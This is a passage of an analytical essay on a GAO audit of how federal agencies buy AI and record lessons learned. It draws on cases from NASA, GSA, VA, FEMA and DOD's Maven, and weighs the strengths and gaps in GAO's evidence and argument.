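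The timing of the department's reporting rule partly explains this. The rule required staff to submit lessons within 90 days of approval to start construction, and again within 90 days of approval to start operations. The plant received its construction approval in 2007, three years before the department began to require a report at that stage, and it never received approval to start operations.

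A rule that calls for lessons only when a project is completed will miss projects that end early, which often yield the most lessons. An AI purchasing rule tied to contract closeout or full deployment could miss them too. VA's suicide prevention tool, for example, never went into production.

### Lessons that people wrote down but did not apply

NASA had learned from losing the Mars Observer spacecraft that a spacecraft should transmit data about its condition during critical moments. The designers of the Mars Polar Lander nevertheless gave it no way to do so during its descent. When NASA lost the lander in December 1999, investigators could identify only a probable cause, that its engines had shut down too early. Data from the descent would have made the crash easier to learn from, although the lack of data did not cause it.

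An example from GSA is more relevant to AI because it concerns purchasing and GSA is responsible for the new repository. GSA negotiates the contracts through which agencies buy telephone and data services. Agencies took 33 months longer than planned to move to a set of these contracts called Networx, finishing in 2013. GAO found that the delay added $66.4 million to the cost of the move, and estimated that agencies missed about $329 million in savings by staying on the old contracts.

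To find out why, GSA had a consultant hold 92 interviews with 117 people, including agency staff and vendors. GSA used this work to write a 2012 report listing 27 lessons and 94 recommendations, then checked the lessons with agencies' chief information officers. GAO judged that GSA had properly collected, analysed and validated its lessons.

GSA did less well at the later steps. Its database of lessons held 38 records, only five of which included a recommendation, and nobody had updated it since November 2010. Staff had not added anything from the 2012 report because they thought it impractical to enter so much detail. GSA also restricted access to the report. A draft of its next strategy included 63 of the 94 recommendations but did not explain how GSA had chosen them. GAO concluded that GSA had only partly stored and shared the lessons, and had not yet prioritized or applied them.

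Four years later, as agencies prepared to move to the contracts that would replace Networx, GAO's *Telecommunications* (2017) compared GSA's guidance with its own list of 35 lessons for agencies. The guidance fully covered 17 lessons, partly covered nine, and omitted seven; the other two did not apply to the new move. One omitted lesson was that agencies should not assume a new contract with the same vendor will be easier than changing vendors. After GAO pointed out the gaps, GSA added the 16 missing or incomplete lessons to its handbook in November 2017 and sent it to the agencies involved.

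By then GSA had made progress on every step GAO had criticized, but the next move was also late. GAO later examined six agencies and found that they finished more than three years after GSA's revised deadline of September 2022. Prices on those agencies' old Networx contracts rose by 206% between February and March 2025.

The delays do not prove that the lessons were useless, since they might have been longer without the handbook. Federal Times' *Federal agencies stuck on legacy telecoms as deadline passes* (2023) attributes part of the delay to the pandemic and the supply shortages that followed. Some agencies also planned poorly. GAO examined five in 2017 and found that none had fully adopted more than one of five recommended planning practices. The Department of Labor did not satisfy GAO on all of them until May 2026. GSA could only give agencies the lessons, and each agency had to find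 the staff, money and time to act on them. The AI repository will depend on other agencies in the same way.

### Organizations that reported more success

For its 2002 audit, GAO also studied organizations known for sharing knowledge well, including Ford and the World Bank. Because it chose them for their reputation, it could not tell how many others had used the same methods and failed. Its descriptions are still useful because they show that these organizations gave people reasons to look for lessons as well as places to store them.

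Ford required each of its plants to raise productivity by 5% a year, so plant managers had their own reason to consult its database of suggested productivity improvements. They trusted the entries because Ford's experts had checked them. Production engineers from different plants met every quarter to discuss how they had used the suggestions. Ford rewarded employees whose lessons it adopted, and considered knowledge sharing in managers' annual evaluations.

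The World Bank spent about 3% of its administrative budget on managing knowledge. Around 120 groups of its staff with common interests, such as urban services, met in person and also used databases. Few agencies are likely to spend that much on lessons from AI purchases. NASA's database cost between $50,000 and $100,000 a year at the time.

The Army influenced GAO's checklist more than any company did. The Army's handbook describes a system for sharing immediate lessons within five days, urgent ones within 30 days and routine ones within 90. GAO presents this as a good method but gives no figures on how well it has worked. The Department of Energy had published a handbook with a similar scheme in 1995, which used a red label for urgent lessons, but cancelled the handbook in 2001.

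The Department of Energy's response to GAO's 2024 audit is the closest parallel to the AI recommendations. GAO had reviewed 20 contracts from 2017 to 2022 and did not always find evidence that contracting officers had considered lessons from earlier purchases. In June 2025 the department changed its purchasing guide to require contracting officers to review earlier lessons while planning a purchase, and to explain in the planning document how the review refined their requirements and strategy. The panels that evaluate vendors' offers must also record possible lessons at each phase, including from awards that the department cancels or terminates after a protest by a rival vendor.

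This is a better design than only requiring lessons to be submitted, because it gives each new buyer a reason to look for them. GAO later accepted the changes as meeting its four recommendations on lessons learned. Its acceptance confirms what the guide now requires but doesn't show whether contracting officers follow it in any meaningful way. An officer could meet the requirement with a stock sentence, much as one NASA manager searched the database only to satisfy a requirement.

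The new guide may also leave out much of what an AI buyer learns. The phases GAO lists run from defining requirements to awarding the contract, but most problems with AI appear after the award.

### Why people do not write lessons or read them

Lack of time was a common complaint in both NASA surveys. One manager told the NASA Office of Inspector General that documenting lessons was "essentially unfunded scope" on projects already short of time and money. Once a spacecraft is in flight, NASA quickly moves the team to other work. In 2009 two senior officials, including the chief engineer, asked teams in a letter to hold a workshop as soon as they finished each major piece of work, while people still remembered it. The chief engineer later acknowledged that the letter had produced no measurable improvement. In 2018 the Department of Energy chose the easier remedy of collecting lessons during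 the peer reviews it already held on large projects. AI buyers could similarly add a question or two to the evaluations OMB already asks for.

Fear of blame is harder to remedy, because managers can't remove it by setting aside time. One manager told GAO that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". GAO recommended incentives, such as awards and links to performance evaluations. NASA's Langley centre was already paying scientists when others used knowledge they had shared. GAO does not report whether this led people to admit more mistakes, and paying for reuse might mainly encourage them to share successes.

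In 2012, NASA managers mostly gave reasons other than fear for not using the database. Fear may have become less important, although managers may also have been reluctant to admit it to an inspector general. Contracting officers have reason to be cautious too, since auditors, members of Congress and losing vendors may be interested in a written account of a mistake.

Many managers also found the lessons irrelevant. In 2001, 53% told GAO that they found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. NASA's remedy was for a committee at each centre to check lessons and put them into a form that others could use. By 2012, five of the ten centres were not using a committee for this, and managers still complained that the entries did not apply to their projects. Some said their technology was too unusual for their lessons to help other projects much.

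Lessons may be easier to reuse for AI purchases than for spacecraft, which are often unique. Many agencies buy the same few commercial models, sometimes on identical terms, so a lesson about one contract could apply almost unchanged to another, at least until the vendor replaces the model.

Even relevant lessons can be hard to find. One NASA official told GAO that reviewing the agency's database took about two weeks. At the time, the database held more than 900 lessons, and NASA never removed old ones. NASA spent about $135,000 designing a replacement and then abandoned it. It later improved the database's search function and linked it to a wider engineering website, but in 2012 managers still called the database outdated and hard to use.

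The Department of Energy and Ford relied less on employees searching for lessons. The department emailed alerts about important lessons, and Ford showed employees new suggestions whenever they opened its database. GAO thought well of both methods but did not measure their effect. Current language models can search and summarize a large collection far better than the tools NASA had, so lessons should now be easier to find, provided someone recorded them.

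Confidentiality limits what people can share, and NASA and GSA handled this in opposite ways. NASA removed sensitive and proprietary material from each lesson before adding it to its database, which the public could read by 2012. Each lesson first needed export control, patent, legal and public affairs clearance. GSA restricted its whole 2012 report on the Networx move because it did not want to reveal who had said what in the interviews. It planned to share the lessons only with the staff preparing the next contracts, so the agencies that would have to make the move could not readily consult them.

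GAO pointed out that GSA could put the lessons in its database without attributing them to anyone. GSA's 2017 handbook shows that GSA could give agencies practical advice without releasing the interviews. Restricting the AI repository to executive branch agencies should make prices easier to share, but officials will still need to check what their contracts allow them to share.

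## How GAO reached its finding, and how well the argument holds

GAO conducted its audit from October 2024 to April 2026. Senators Peters and Tillis had requested a general review of federal AI purchases. Peters was the senior minority member of the committee that oversees government operations, and Tillis chaired a subcommittee on intellectual property. GAO examined how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they face, and how prepared they are to share what they know. The finding about lessons learned covers only the last of these topics and takes up about three pages of the report.

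### What GAO examined

GAO selected five agencies. It chose DHS and DOD because their AI buying was relatively mature, and DHS and VA because they had many high-impact uses. It added GSA and the Department of Commerce because both have government-wide responsibilities for AI purchasing.

At Commerce, GAO looked mainly at government-wide work by senior purchasing officials and by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops ways to test AI. It did not study any AI system that Commerce had bought, so it made no recommendation to the department and did not report whether Commerce records lessons. GAO did include Commerce officials' answers in its account of the difficulties of buying AI.

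When GAO says that officials at all five agencies named a difficulty, their agreement is partly a result of how GAO selected the difficulties. GAO started with problems that officials at most of the agencies had raised, grouped the most common into six areas, and then checked that each area was a problem at all five. It would have excluded a difficulty that only two agencies faced at the first step.

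GAO chose 13 purchases for close study from the four agencies other than Commerce. It searched news reports and public inventories of AI uses, then confirmed with officials that each candidate involved a contract. Leaders at one agency suggested a recent purchase that was not in the public inventory. DOD does not have to publish an inventory, so GAO picked the four DOD purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

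| Agency | Purchases GAO studied | Example GAO uses in its finding |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Alerts about unusual network activity; building damage assessment; disaster-planning tool; face matching at airports | Damage assessment: officials kept no record of their feedback to the vendor |
| DOD | NIPRGPT; Cyclops; Project Linchpin; Maven | Maven: officials improved later contracts after problems with early ones |
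| GSA | Building maintenance chatbot; USAi | USAi: officials reused terms that had worked in earlier purchases |
| VA | Support for deciding benefit claims; seizure detection software; SoKat's suicide prevention tool | SoKat: officials recorded no lessons |

GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements connected with these purchases, along with supporting documents. It interviewed the agencies' senior purchasing leaders and the officials who ran the purchases, asking how, if at all, they documented lessons. It also made "targeted reviews" of the agencies' AI policies to check some of what the officials said.

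GAO based its finding about lessons mostly on the interviews and checked it against the policies. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* mentions the 44 contracts but correctly attributes the finding to GAO's conversations with officials. GAO does not say how many of the contract files contained a record of lessons.

### What 13 purchases can show

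GAO calls its sample "nongeneralizable". It chose purchases to cover different kinds of AI, different contract types, custom and commercial systems, and every stage from development to retirement, rather than choosing at random. A sample like this can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. For example, three of the 13 systems were out of use by February 2026, but this can't be used to estimate how often agencies abandon the AI they buy, because GAO deliberately looked for purchases at the end of their lives.

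This limit weakens the finding less than one might expect. GAO did not need a sample to find out whether a department's policy requires officials to record lessons. One purchase with no recorded lessons is also enough to show that an agency does not collect them from every purchase.

GAO's evidence is weaker for DOD and GSA, though. The report describes a case of unrecorded experience at VA and another at DHS, but its examples from DOD and GSA are of officials who had learned something and used it. The finding for those two agencies therefore depends entirely on what officials said and on the policy check.

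GAO also does not say whether officials wrote down lessons from the other nine purchases. It had asked them about this, so it could presumably have published a count. The sample was not generalizable, but a count would still have shown whether SoKat and the damage assessment tool were typical of the 13 purchases or the worst.

GAO's sampling probably did not make the agencies look worse than they are. GAO found some of the purchases it considered through the news, and purchases that get press coverage are likely to get more attention from managers too. Officials who do not collect lessons from those purchases are unlikely to collect them from less prominent ones.

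### The finding in four parts

Government auditors usually build a finding from four elements: the criteria, or what should be happening; the condition, or what is happening; the cause of the difference; and its effect. GAO does not label these elements in this report, but they are easy to identify.

GAO judged the four agencies against M-25-22, in which OMB said that agencies should share knowledge through GSA's repository. GAO found that they were not systematically collecting lessons from AI purchases, including those they had discontinued, because their policies did not require it. As a result, GAO said, agencies miss chances to reuse good practice and run a greater risk of avoidable mistakes.

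GAO words its finding more strongly in some parts of the report than in others. In the summary, it writes that the agencies were "not yet" collecting lessons systematically. In the main text they are "not consistently prepared" to share knowledge, and in the conclusions they "were not prepared". "Not consistently" fits the evidence best, since the officials in charge of Maven and USAi had useful lessons to offer.

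GAO found that the agencies' policies do not require officials to collect lessons learned, which leaves officials free to start now. The ExecutiveGov article *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* misreports this as a ban. It says the agencies cannot comply with OMB's guidance because of internal policies that "prohibit them from collecting lessons learned".

Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* is closer. It reports that leaders blamed their policies for "not motivating" the collection of lessons. But it wrongly says OMB's memorandum "established" the repository, when OMB only told GSA to build one.

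### VA's suicide prevention tool

VA found SoKat, a small company, through a contest that VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute ran in 2020 and 2021 for firms with AI tools that could help veterans. SoKat won second place and $25,000 for a chatbot that could work with veterans' medical records, according to VA. In April 2022 the company announced a contract to pilot a different product, its engine for detecting suicidal thoughts. The announcement, which GovForum reproduces, describes the contract as "sole source", meaning that VA awarded it without competition after doing market research.

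VA retired the engine about nine months after the announcement because it had decided the engine was not worth the extra cost. Officials told GAO that they had not documented any lessons. GAO calls this a missed opportunity because VA has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

VA's inventories help show who might have used those lessons. Government Executive (2025) reports that four of the 227 AI uses in VA's 2024 inventory were largely about identifying veterans at high risk of suicide. One searches clinical notes for signs of suicidal thinking in patients receiving specialist care for post-traumatic stress disorder. Since SoKat's engine also looked for such signs in written text, lessons from its pilot would probably have been relevant.

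The case is weaker for the other three. REACH VET identifies the 0.1% of veterans at highest risk, and VA launched it in 2017, well before the SoKat pilot. Another tool predicts the risk of a suicide- or overdose-related event within a year, and the last identifies veterans who have both access to a gun and an active opioid use disorder. The people running these tools would have had limited use for notes on how well software reads survey comments, but they might still have learned from how VA decided that an improvement was too small to pay for.

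VA also has newer projects that could use the lessons. Its 2025 inventory includes a plan to analyse both the sound and the language of calls to the Veterans Crisis Line, according to Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). The project had not yet been deployed. Its managers will face the same question that SoKat's did: how much better must a new tool be than VA's present methods?

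VA has been using AI for nearly the same job as SoKat's engine. In Nextgov's *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis* (2024), VA official John Boerstler describes a language-processing tool that scans survey comments for signs of distress and automatically alerts the crisis line. This may be one of the existing tools that SoKat's engine failed to beat, although neither Boerstler nor GAO says so. If VA considers replacing the tool, the results of the SoKat pilot would be an obvious first source to consult.

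GAO does not report those results either. It gives no figures for the engine's accuracy or price, and does not name the tools VA compared it with. Officials must have made some comparison to reach their decision, and the evidence for it may still be in VA's files. If it is, VA could still write a lesson that people who weren't involved in the purchase could find and use.

### FEMA's damage assessments

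FEMA's tool estimated damage to buildings from aerial images taken after a disaster. According to FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* (2025), the aim is to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours. The OECD reports that after Hurricane Ian, FEMA used the tool to classify damage to more than a million structures, which reduced the number that people had to review.

FEMA officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor so that it could improve the model, but they did not document this feedback or their concern about the model's accuracy in new regions. If the vendor kept its own notes, it would know more about the tool's weaknesses than the next FEMA official to use it.

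FEMA had recently decided to keep using the vendor for disaster relief for another 12 months. GAO stresses the risk that staff elsewhere in the country might use the same contract without knowing how reliable the system had been.

An entry in the report's appendix weakens this warning. DHS officials told GAO in February 2026, two months before publication, that the damage assessment effort had ended and that FEMA no longer used it. GAO does not reconcile the two statements. It gives no date for the 12-month extension, so FEMA may have stopped early or the period may have run out. FEMA might also have kept the vendor for other work. DHS sent GAO comments on "several accuracy, contextual, and other issues" that month, so GAO may have learned that the effort had ended too late to reconsider the example.

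Even if FEMA has stopped using the tool, the lesson about dwellings would still help anyone buying a similar system, who could test it on local housing before signing a contract. The end of the project also makes the lack of a record more serious, because the staff who knew about the problem may move to other work.

FEMA had also stopped using its AI tool for disaster planning by February 2026, so half of GAO's DHS sample was out of use before the report appeared. GAO does not say why either project ended or whether anyone wrote down what FEMA had learned. Asking whether anyone had would have been a good test of GAO's finding, since by then DHS had read the draft recommendation to collect lessons systematically.

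### The argument

GAO's reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. OMB expects agencies to share what they know about buying AI.
2. Agencies cannot share lessons that they have not recorded.
3. The four agencies do not record lessons systematically.
4. They do not do so because no policy requires it.
5. Recorded lessons would help later buyers to avoid mistakes.

The claim about what agencies do is the best supported, and the claim about preventing mistakes has the least direct evidence.

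### OMB's expectation and the timing

M-25-22 encourages agencies to contribute to the repository but probably does not require them to. That is enough for GAO's argument, which relies only on agencies being expected to contribute. The more serious problem is that GAO applies this new expectation to earlier purchases and to policies that agencies were still revising.

The agencies signed all 44 contracts and agreements before OMB issued M-25-22 in April 2025. VA had retired SoKat's engine more than two years before the memo, and GAO had started its audit six months before it. GAO checked the agencies' policies as of September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. It published its report 15 weeks after the deadline without saying whether the agencies had met it.

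The press article *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) says that agencies are not systematically collecting lessons "despite White House guidance". The guidance existed at the time of publication, but the wording suggests that agencies had long ignored it, although it was new.

An older memorandum would have supported GAO's case better. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) told a council of agencies' chief AI officers to decide what purchasing information to collect for the executive branch. At a minimum, the council was to consider "lessons learned from successful and unsuccessful attempts to acquire AI" and problems agencies had found in AI they had bought. Senior officials at each agency were then to work together to collect the information the council had chosen.

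This is very close to what GAO now recommends, and it expressly includes failures. OMB issued memorandum M-24-18 a month before GAO's audit began and replaced it during the audit with M-25-22, which does not mention lessons learned. GAO lists M-24-18 in a timeline but does not judge the agencies by it, possibly because GAO believed it had lapsed in January 2025.

OMB may have dropped the phrase because it no longer wanted agencies to do this work, or because it was cutting a 36-page document to 13 pages. The change makes it harder to argue that M-25-22 implies a duty to collect lessons. OMB's earlier use of the phrase also shows that GAO did not invent the idea.

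M-24-18 would not have removed the timing problem, because it too came after VA had retired SoKat's engine. Its rules for ordinary AI contracts applied only to solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024). The agencies had signed every contract in GAO's sample by then. But OMB did not limit the request for lessons to new contracts, so agencies could have started with their earlier purchases.

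GAO has a reasonable answer to the objection about timing. It was examining whether agencies were prepared to share knowledge, not whether they had broken a rule. Older purchases are relevant to that question because they provided most of the experience agencies could share.

The agencies' replies to GAO's draft also suggest that waiting for the deadline would have changed little, at least at DHS and VA. DHS wrote in February 2026, six weeks after the deadline, that it would add a section on collecting lessons to its guide to buying AI. VA still had to identify a process for collecting them.

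The timing therefore weakens any suggestion that the agencies disobeyed OMB, but GAO's description of their practice still largely holds. GAO could have avoided the problem by using the six-step process for learning lessons that it had applied to GSA's telecommunications contracts in 2013, because those steps were good practice long before OMB issued M-25-22.

### Sharing without records

GAO's claim that systematic collection must come first does not hold for standard clauses and negotiated prices, which officials can upload straight from their contracts.

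OMB has provided another way to spread good practice. Vought says the Chief AI Officer Council will periodically review how agencies handle data ownership and intellectual property in AI purchases and encourage them to adopt consistent methods. The council can do this by reading agencies' procedures, even if no one has recorded any lessons.

GAO's audit shows that people can also pass on lessons from memory. The officials in charge of Maven and USAi explained in interviews what they had learned, and GAO published it in a table. GSA officials had already reused terms from earlier AI purchases, although no policy required them to record which terms had worked.

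But memory is useful only while the right people are still in their jobs and someone thinks to ask them. GAO had 18 months and the authority to question officials. A contracting officer at another agency has neither, and would not know that FEMA had noticed a problem with types of dwelling. GAO's claim is convincing for accounts of what went wrong and why, since contracts rarely contain them, but much less convincing for clauses and prices.

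### Whether the agencies lack a process

GAO says it reviewed the four agencies' AI policies, but does not mention reviewing their general purchasing rules. A general rule could require an agency to collect lessons from every purchase without mentioning AI. The Department of Energy now has such a rule in its general purchasing guide, and a review limited to AI policies would miss it. Bureaus within a department might also have their own procedures.

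The interviews partly fill this gap. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that their departmental "policies and guidance" did not require them to document lessons, and senior leaders confirmed this. They had good reason to mention a general rule if they knew of one, because it would have spared their agencies public criticism. The agencies also had a chance to correct the draft. DHS disputed some details but accepted the recommendation.

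Two agencies had recognized the value of this knowledge years earlier. In June 2022, DOD planned a toolkit for AI buyers with standard wording for solicitations, criteria for evaluating systems, and clauses on testing and data rights. It was reportedly still under development in September 2025. GSA's *AI Guide for Government*, also from June 2022, recommends using lessons learned to help less experienced staff. VA was not required to follow that advice, and it retired SoKat's engine seven months after GSA published it.

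### Whether a missing rule is the cause

The cause GAO gives, the lack of a requirement, overlaps with the condition it reports. If systematic collection means recording lessons by a required process, then agencies without a requirement almost by definition do not collect lessons systematically. GAO needs to explain why officials at VA and FEMA wrote nothing down even though nobody was preventing them.

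GAO's explanation comes from agency officials, who may find it easier to point to a gap in policy than to say that they were too busy or did not want to document a failure. NASA required managers to submit lessons, but many did not know of the rule or ignored it, which gives reason to doubt the explanation. GAO does not compare the four agencies with any that already require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so it cannot show how much difference a rule makes.

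Agencies may also have had nowhere to send the lessons, since GSA's repository was not yet due when GAO checked the policies. Officials are less likely to write up lessons for people they don't know when they have no way to share them.

Even so, the lack of a rule probably contributed to agencies' failure to collect lessons systematically. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's most productive site for several years, had its own process for collecting lessons. A requirement also lets a manager set aside time for the work, and makes someone responsible for recording failures that everyone involved would rather forget. GAO has identified something that department heads can change quickly, but it has not shown that changing it would be enough.

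### Whether recorded lessons would prevent mistakes

GAO predicts that without better sharing of lessons, buyers are "more likely to make avoidable mistakes". It did not measure what repeated mistakes cost the government or identify any purchase in which an agency repeated an error because an earlier buyer had left no record. The headline of Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* states this prediction as fact, although the article itself describes GAO's concern more accurately.

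GAO cites the billions of dollars that VA failed to save on its common purchases only to show that OMB's guidance achieves little until agencies act on it. That sum is not an estimate of what agencies would save by collecting lessons from AI purchases.

GAO's direct evidence that collecting lessons would help comes from the people who would use them. Officials at all the selected agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that lessons from other federal buyers would have helped. Their statements are some evidence of a benefit, because they know what they had trouble finding out. But people readily say they would use a resource like this, and many NASA managers who had one did not find it useful.

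GAO could have looked for stronger evidence in its own sample. The 44 contracts and agreements cover more than six years, so GAO could have checked them in date order to see whether later buyers left out the same protections as earlier ones, and then asked those buyers whether a warning would have changed their decisions. A few clear examples, with the cost of fixing each omission, would have given readers some idea of how much the problem matters.

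The recommendation may still be worthwhile without such figures, because recording lessons is cheap compared with buying AI. If writing up each of the 1,743 federal AI contracts that Dawson and colleagues counted in 2026 took 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the total would be about $3.5 million, or 0.05% of the $7.2 billion that agencies had committed to AI contracts. Even if checking the lessons, clearing them for release and maintaining the repository raised the cost tenfold, it would be only about 0.5%.

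The hours and the hourly rate are assumptions, but the result does not depend much on them. Even at the higher cost, lessons would pay for themselves if they saved agencies one dollar in every 200 they commit to AI. The lessons can save that money only if buyers read them before signing a contract.

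## Six problems in buying AI, and what buyers learned about them

GAO sorts the difficulties officials described into six areas. Three affect an agency's AI purchases in general: access to technical experts, rights over data and intellectual property, and slow contracting. The other three arise in individual purchases, when officials write requirements and contract terms, test a system, or work out what it will cost.

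For each area, GAO also summarizes what officials learned from DOD's Maven and GSA's USAi. These 12 entries suggest what the repository might hold. Most describe what officials did, without explaining what had gone wrong or whether the change helped. The clearest exception is the entry on Maven's early contracts, which lacked requirements that officials could enforce. Most of the USAi entries describe choices whose results nobody knew yet, because GSA had launched the platform only in 2025 and was still testing models before awarding multi-year contracts.

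### Technical experts

An agency that cannot judge a technology has to rely on the people selling it. The problem can start when the agency sets its evaluation factors, the criteria it announces in the solicitation and then uses to compare offers. Officials from VA's Automated Decision Support, which uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims, told GAO that they struggled to set effective factors because they had too little technical expertise.

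GAO does not quote the factors, but this could happen if a solicitation required experience with machine learning, because almost every vendor would qualify. If VA instead asked vendors to extract dates and diagnoses from 500 sample claims that its staff had already checked, the scores would differ on something that matters to veterans. Only someone who understands the technology is likely to think of this test. VA could not simply add the test after offers had arrived, because an agency has to choose by the factors it announced.

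Agencies also need experts after they award a contract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, buys software that raises an alert when activity on a network looks unusual. Officials there rely on specialists to oversee the vendor, because it takes expertise to tell whether the alerts point to real attacks and whether the software is missing others. They told GAO that trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed their purchasing work.

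GAO doesn't report how long the delays were or which tasks had to wait, and another agency would need to know both. A note that an agency was short of data scientists would not help the next buyer plan. If the note recorded that reviewing the technical proposals took a data scientist three weeks, and that nobody was free for two months, the next buyer could reserve someone's time before issuing the solicitation. VA's most useful record would be its evaluation factors, with notes on which ones failed to separate strong offers from weak ones.

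Maven's officials built a network of teams that included computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. GSA's chief officers for AI, information, privacy and cybersecurity worked closely together on USAi. Both approaches depend on the agency already employing such people. OMB also tells agencies to assemble teams with varied expertise, but that does not give them any more experts. A short-staffed agency would learn more from an account of which decisions on Maven needed an engineer and which a contracting officer could have made alone.

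### Data and intellectual property

An AI contract has to settle who may do what with the data the agency supplies, the system's outputs, the software, and any improvements the vendor makes using the agency's data. The government's rights vary with who paid for the development and whether the product is commercial. An agency that does not negotiate these rights may be able to use a system but not share the results. This is why FEMA could not share its damage assessments with federal and state partners.

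Officials in charge of some of the more established purchases told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. This makes sense because a better model will probably replace today's within a few years, and an agency that has kept its data, especially hand-labelled examples, can use it to train or test the replacement.

Buyers who know this can still find the clauses hard to write. NGA, the intelligence agency that ran the Maven purchase GAO reviewed, struggled to decide before awarding contracts how many rights it needed to keep later contracts competitive. It held a two-day summit of legal, programme and contracting staff, and officials still wanted more training afterwards. They reported that their later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership, but GAO does not print those terms. Other buyers would find the wording, and the problem that prompted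 it, far more useful than the news that it had improved.

GSA wrote a privacy policy and contract language for USAi that define who owns the data and limit vendors' access to users' conversations with the chatbots. Other agencies could copy both with few changes, because any agency that gives its staff a commercial chatbot has the same concerns.

Owning data is of little use to an agency that cannot move it. The Air Force closed its chatbot, NIPRGPT, on 31 December 2025, when the contract ended. DOD had introduced a replacement, GenAI.mil, available to its whole workforce, on 9 December. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users had three weeks to transfer their work and the Air Force had not provided an export tool. Users would lose their chat histories, and their uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force told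 them to copy anything important themselves and promised more guidance.

More than 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, so even a small amount of copying by each would have taken a lot of staff time. A buyer could avoid the problem by requiring the vendor to supply an export tool and testing it before staff start storing work in the system. The contract could also keep the old system available for a few months after the new one opens. GAO's April 2026 report marks three of the 13 purchases it studied as retired, but still describes NIPRGPT as in use. Counting NIPRGPT, at least four had ended by then.

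Maven offers a lesson about depending on a supplier. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the Maven Smart System from the wider Maven programme, which includes the image-recognition models that NGA produced. The Maven Smart System is a platform, built on Palantir software, that puts those models' detections and many other kinds of intelligence on one screen. Its language functions ran on a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude.

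When the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude in 2026, DOD could not quickly switch to another model, because preparing one to run on classified networks takes a lot of work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that DOD had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would not be again. Any agency could apply this lesson by approving and testing a second model before it needs one. A note that only warned against Claude's supplier would now be out of date, since GSA's price list offers agencies a discount on Claude until January 2029.

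### Slow contracting

Senior leaders at VA told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award. Agencies have to research the market, and approval alone can take up to a year. At that pace, the leaders said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. The delay also means vendors have to bid on outdated requirements, because officials describe the technology they know at the start.

Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides infrastructure and testing for Army AI, said that the traditional plan of five years of development followed by operations and maintenance does not suit AI. A model may need retraining within months of going into use, when the programme has already moved its money and staff from development to maintenance.

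FEMA got its hazard-planning tool sooner by using an existing contract, but gave up any right to require testing after the award. That may still have been the right choice if communities needed the help quickly. GAO does not say what the deadlines were or whether FEMA asked the vendor for better terms.

The next office to use that contract would want to know which term was missing, whether the vendor would have accepted it, and what FEMA did instead. GAO's account concerns what FEMA could demand of the vendor, and it doesn't suggest that the contract stopped FEMA from running its own tests. Staff could have compared the tool's draft plans with ones that experienced planners had written.

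Maven and USAi dealt with different parts of the delay. Maven's officials used Agile development, in which a team delivers software in small pieces and adjusts its plans as users respond. They held weekly planning meetings and worked in 90-day "sprints". Agile development gets software to users sooner once a contract exists, but does not shorten the time needed to award one. USAi shortens that time for other agencies because GSA has already made arrangements with the model developers and secured the cloud infrastructure.

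Maven has since moved towards the traditional process. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which has its own place in DOD's multi-year budget, by the end of September. Feinberg promised "stable funding" in the memo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). He also put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts and moved oversight from NGA to DOD's chief digital and AI office, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear whether DOD met the September deadline.

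DOD founded Project Maven in 2017 and took nine years to decide that the platform needed this status. Quick, flexible awards seem to have suited the early work, but a system that every military command uses also needs predictable funding. Officials running successful pilots elsewhere will face the same decision, and would benefit from knowing which problems persuaded DOD to change.

### Requirements and contract terms

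DOD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. NGA officials later found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries that Agile development depends on, because the contracts did not clearly require them. The officials now add metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

This entry comes closest in GAO's report to a complete lesson because it connects a decision with its consequence and a remedy, but it lacks the metrics. An invented example might read: "Each weekly release must mark at least 90% of the trucks in a set of images that the vendor has not seen. The vendor must correct, at its own expense, any release that falls short." An agency buying software to find errors in claim forms could quickly adapt those terms. Without such detail, the lesson only repeats OMB's existing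 instruction to define requirements clearly.

DOD may have been right not to wait until it could write better requirements. In 2017 it had little experience of what such models could do, and a badly chosen accuracy target might have excluded useful systems or rewarded useless ones. The loose early contracts may have been a reasonable way to find out what to ask for. If so, the main lesson is that an agency can leave its requirements open while the contracts are small, provided that it tightens them before spending heavily.

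OMB's advice allows for this. OMB asks for clear and specific requirements, but it also encourages agencies to describe the result they want and let vendors decide how to achieve it. A target for finding trucks is clear and specific, and it leaves the choice of model to the vendor.

VA officials told GAO that the department's standard AI contract language was outdated and that its standard security terms did not sufficiently protect veterans' information in Automated Decision Support. They were writing more comprehensive terms and said that government-wide standard language would help them hold vendors accountable.

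GAO does not report what the old terms failed to cover. They may not have addressed a vendor keeping claim files to improve its model, or sending them to another company's model for processing. VA should record the gap alongside the new clause so that people can tell whether the clause is still adequate when the technology changes again.

The USAi entry has a similar weakness. GSA reused terms that included frameworks setting out the service it expected, but GAO does not say which purchases the terms came from or how GSA judged that they had worked. A clause may seem to have worked only because no vendor ever broke it.

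### Testing

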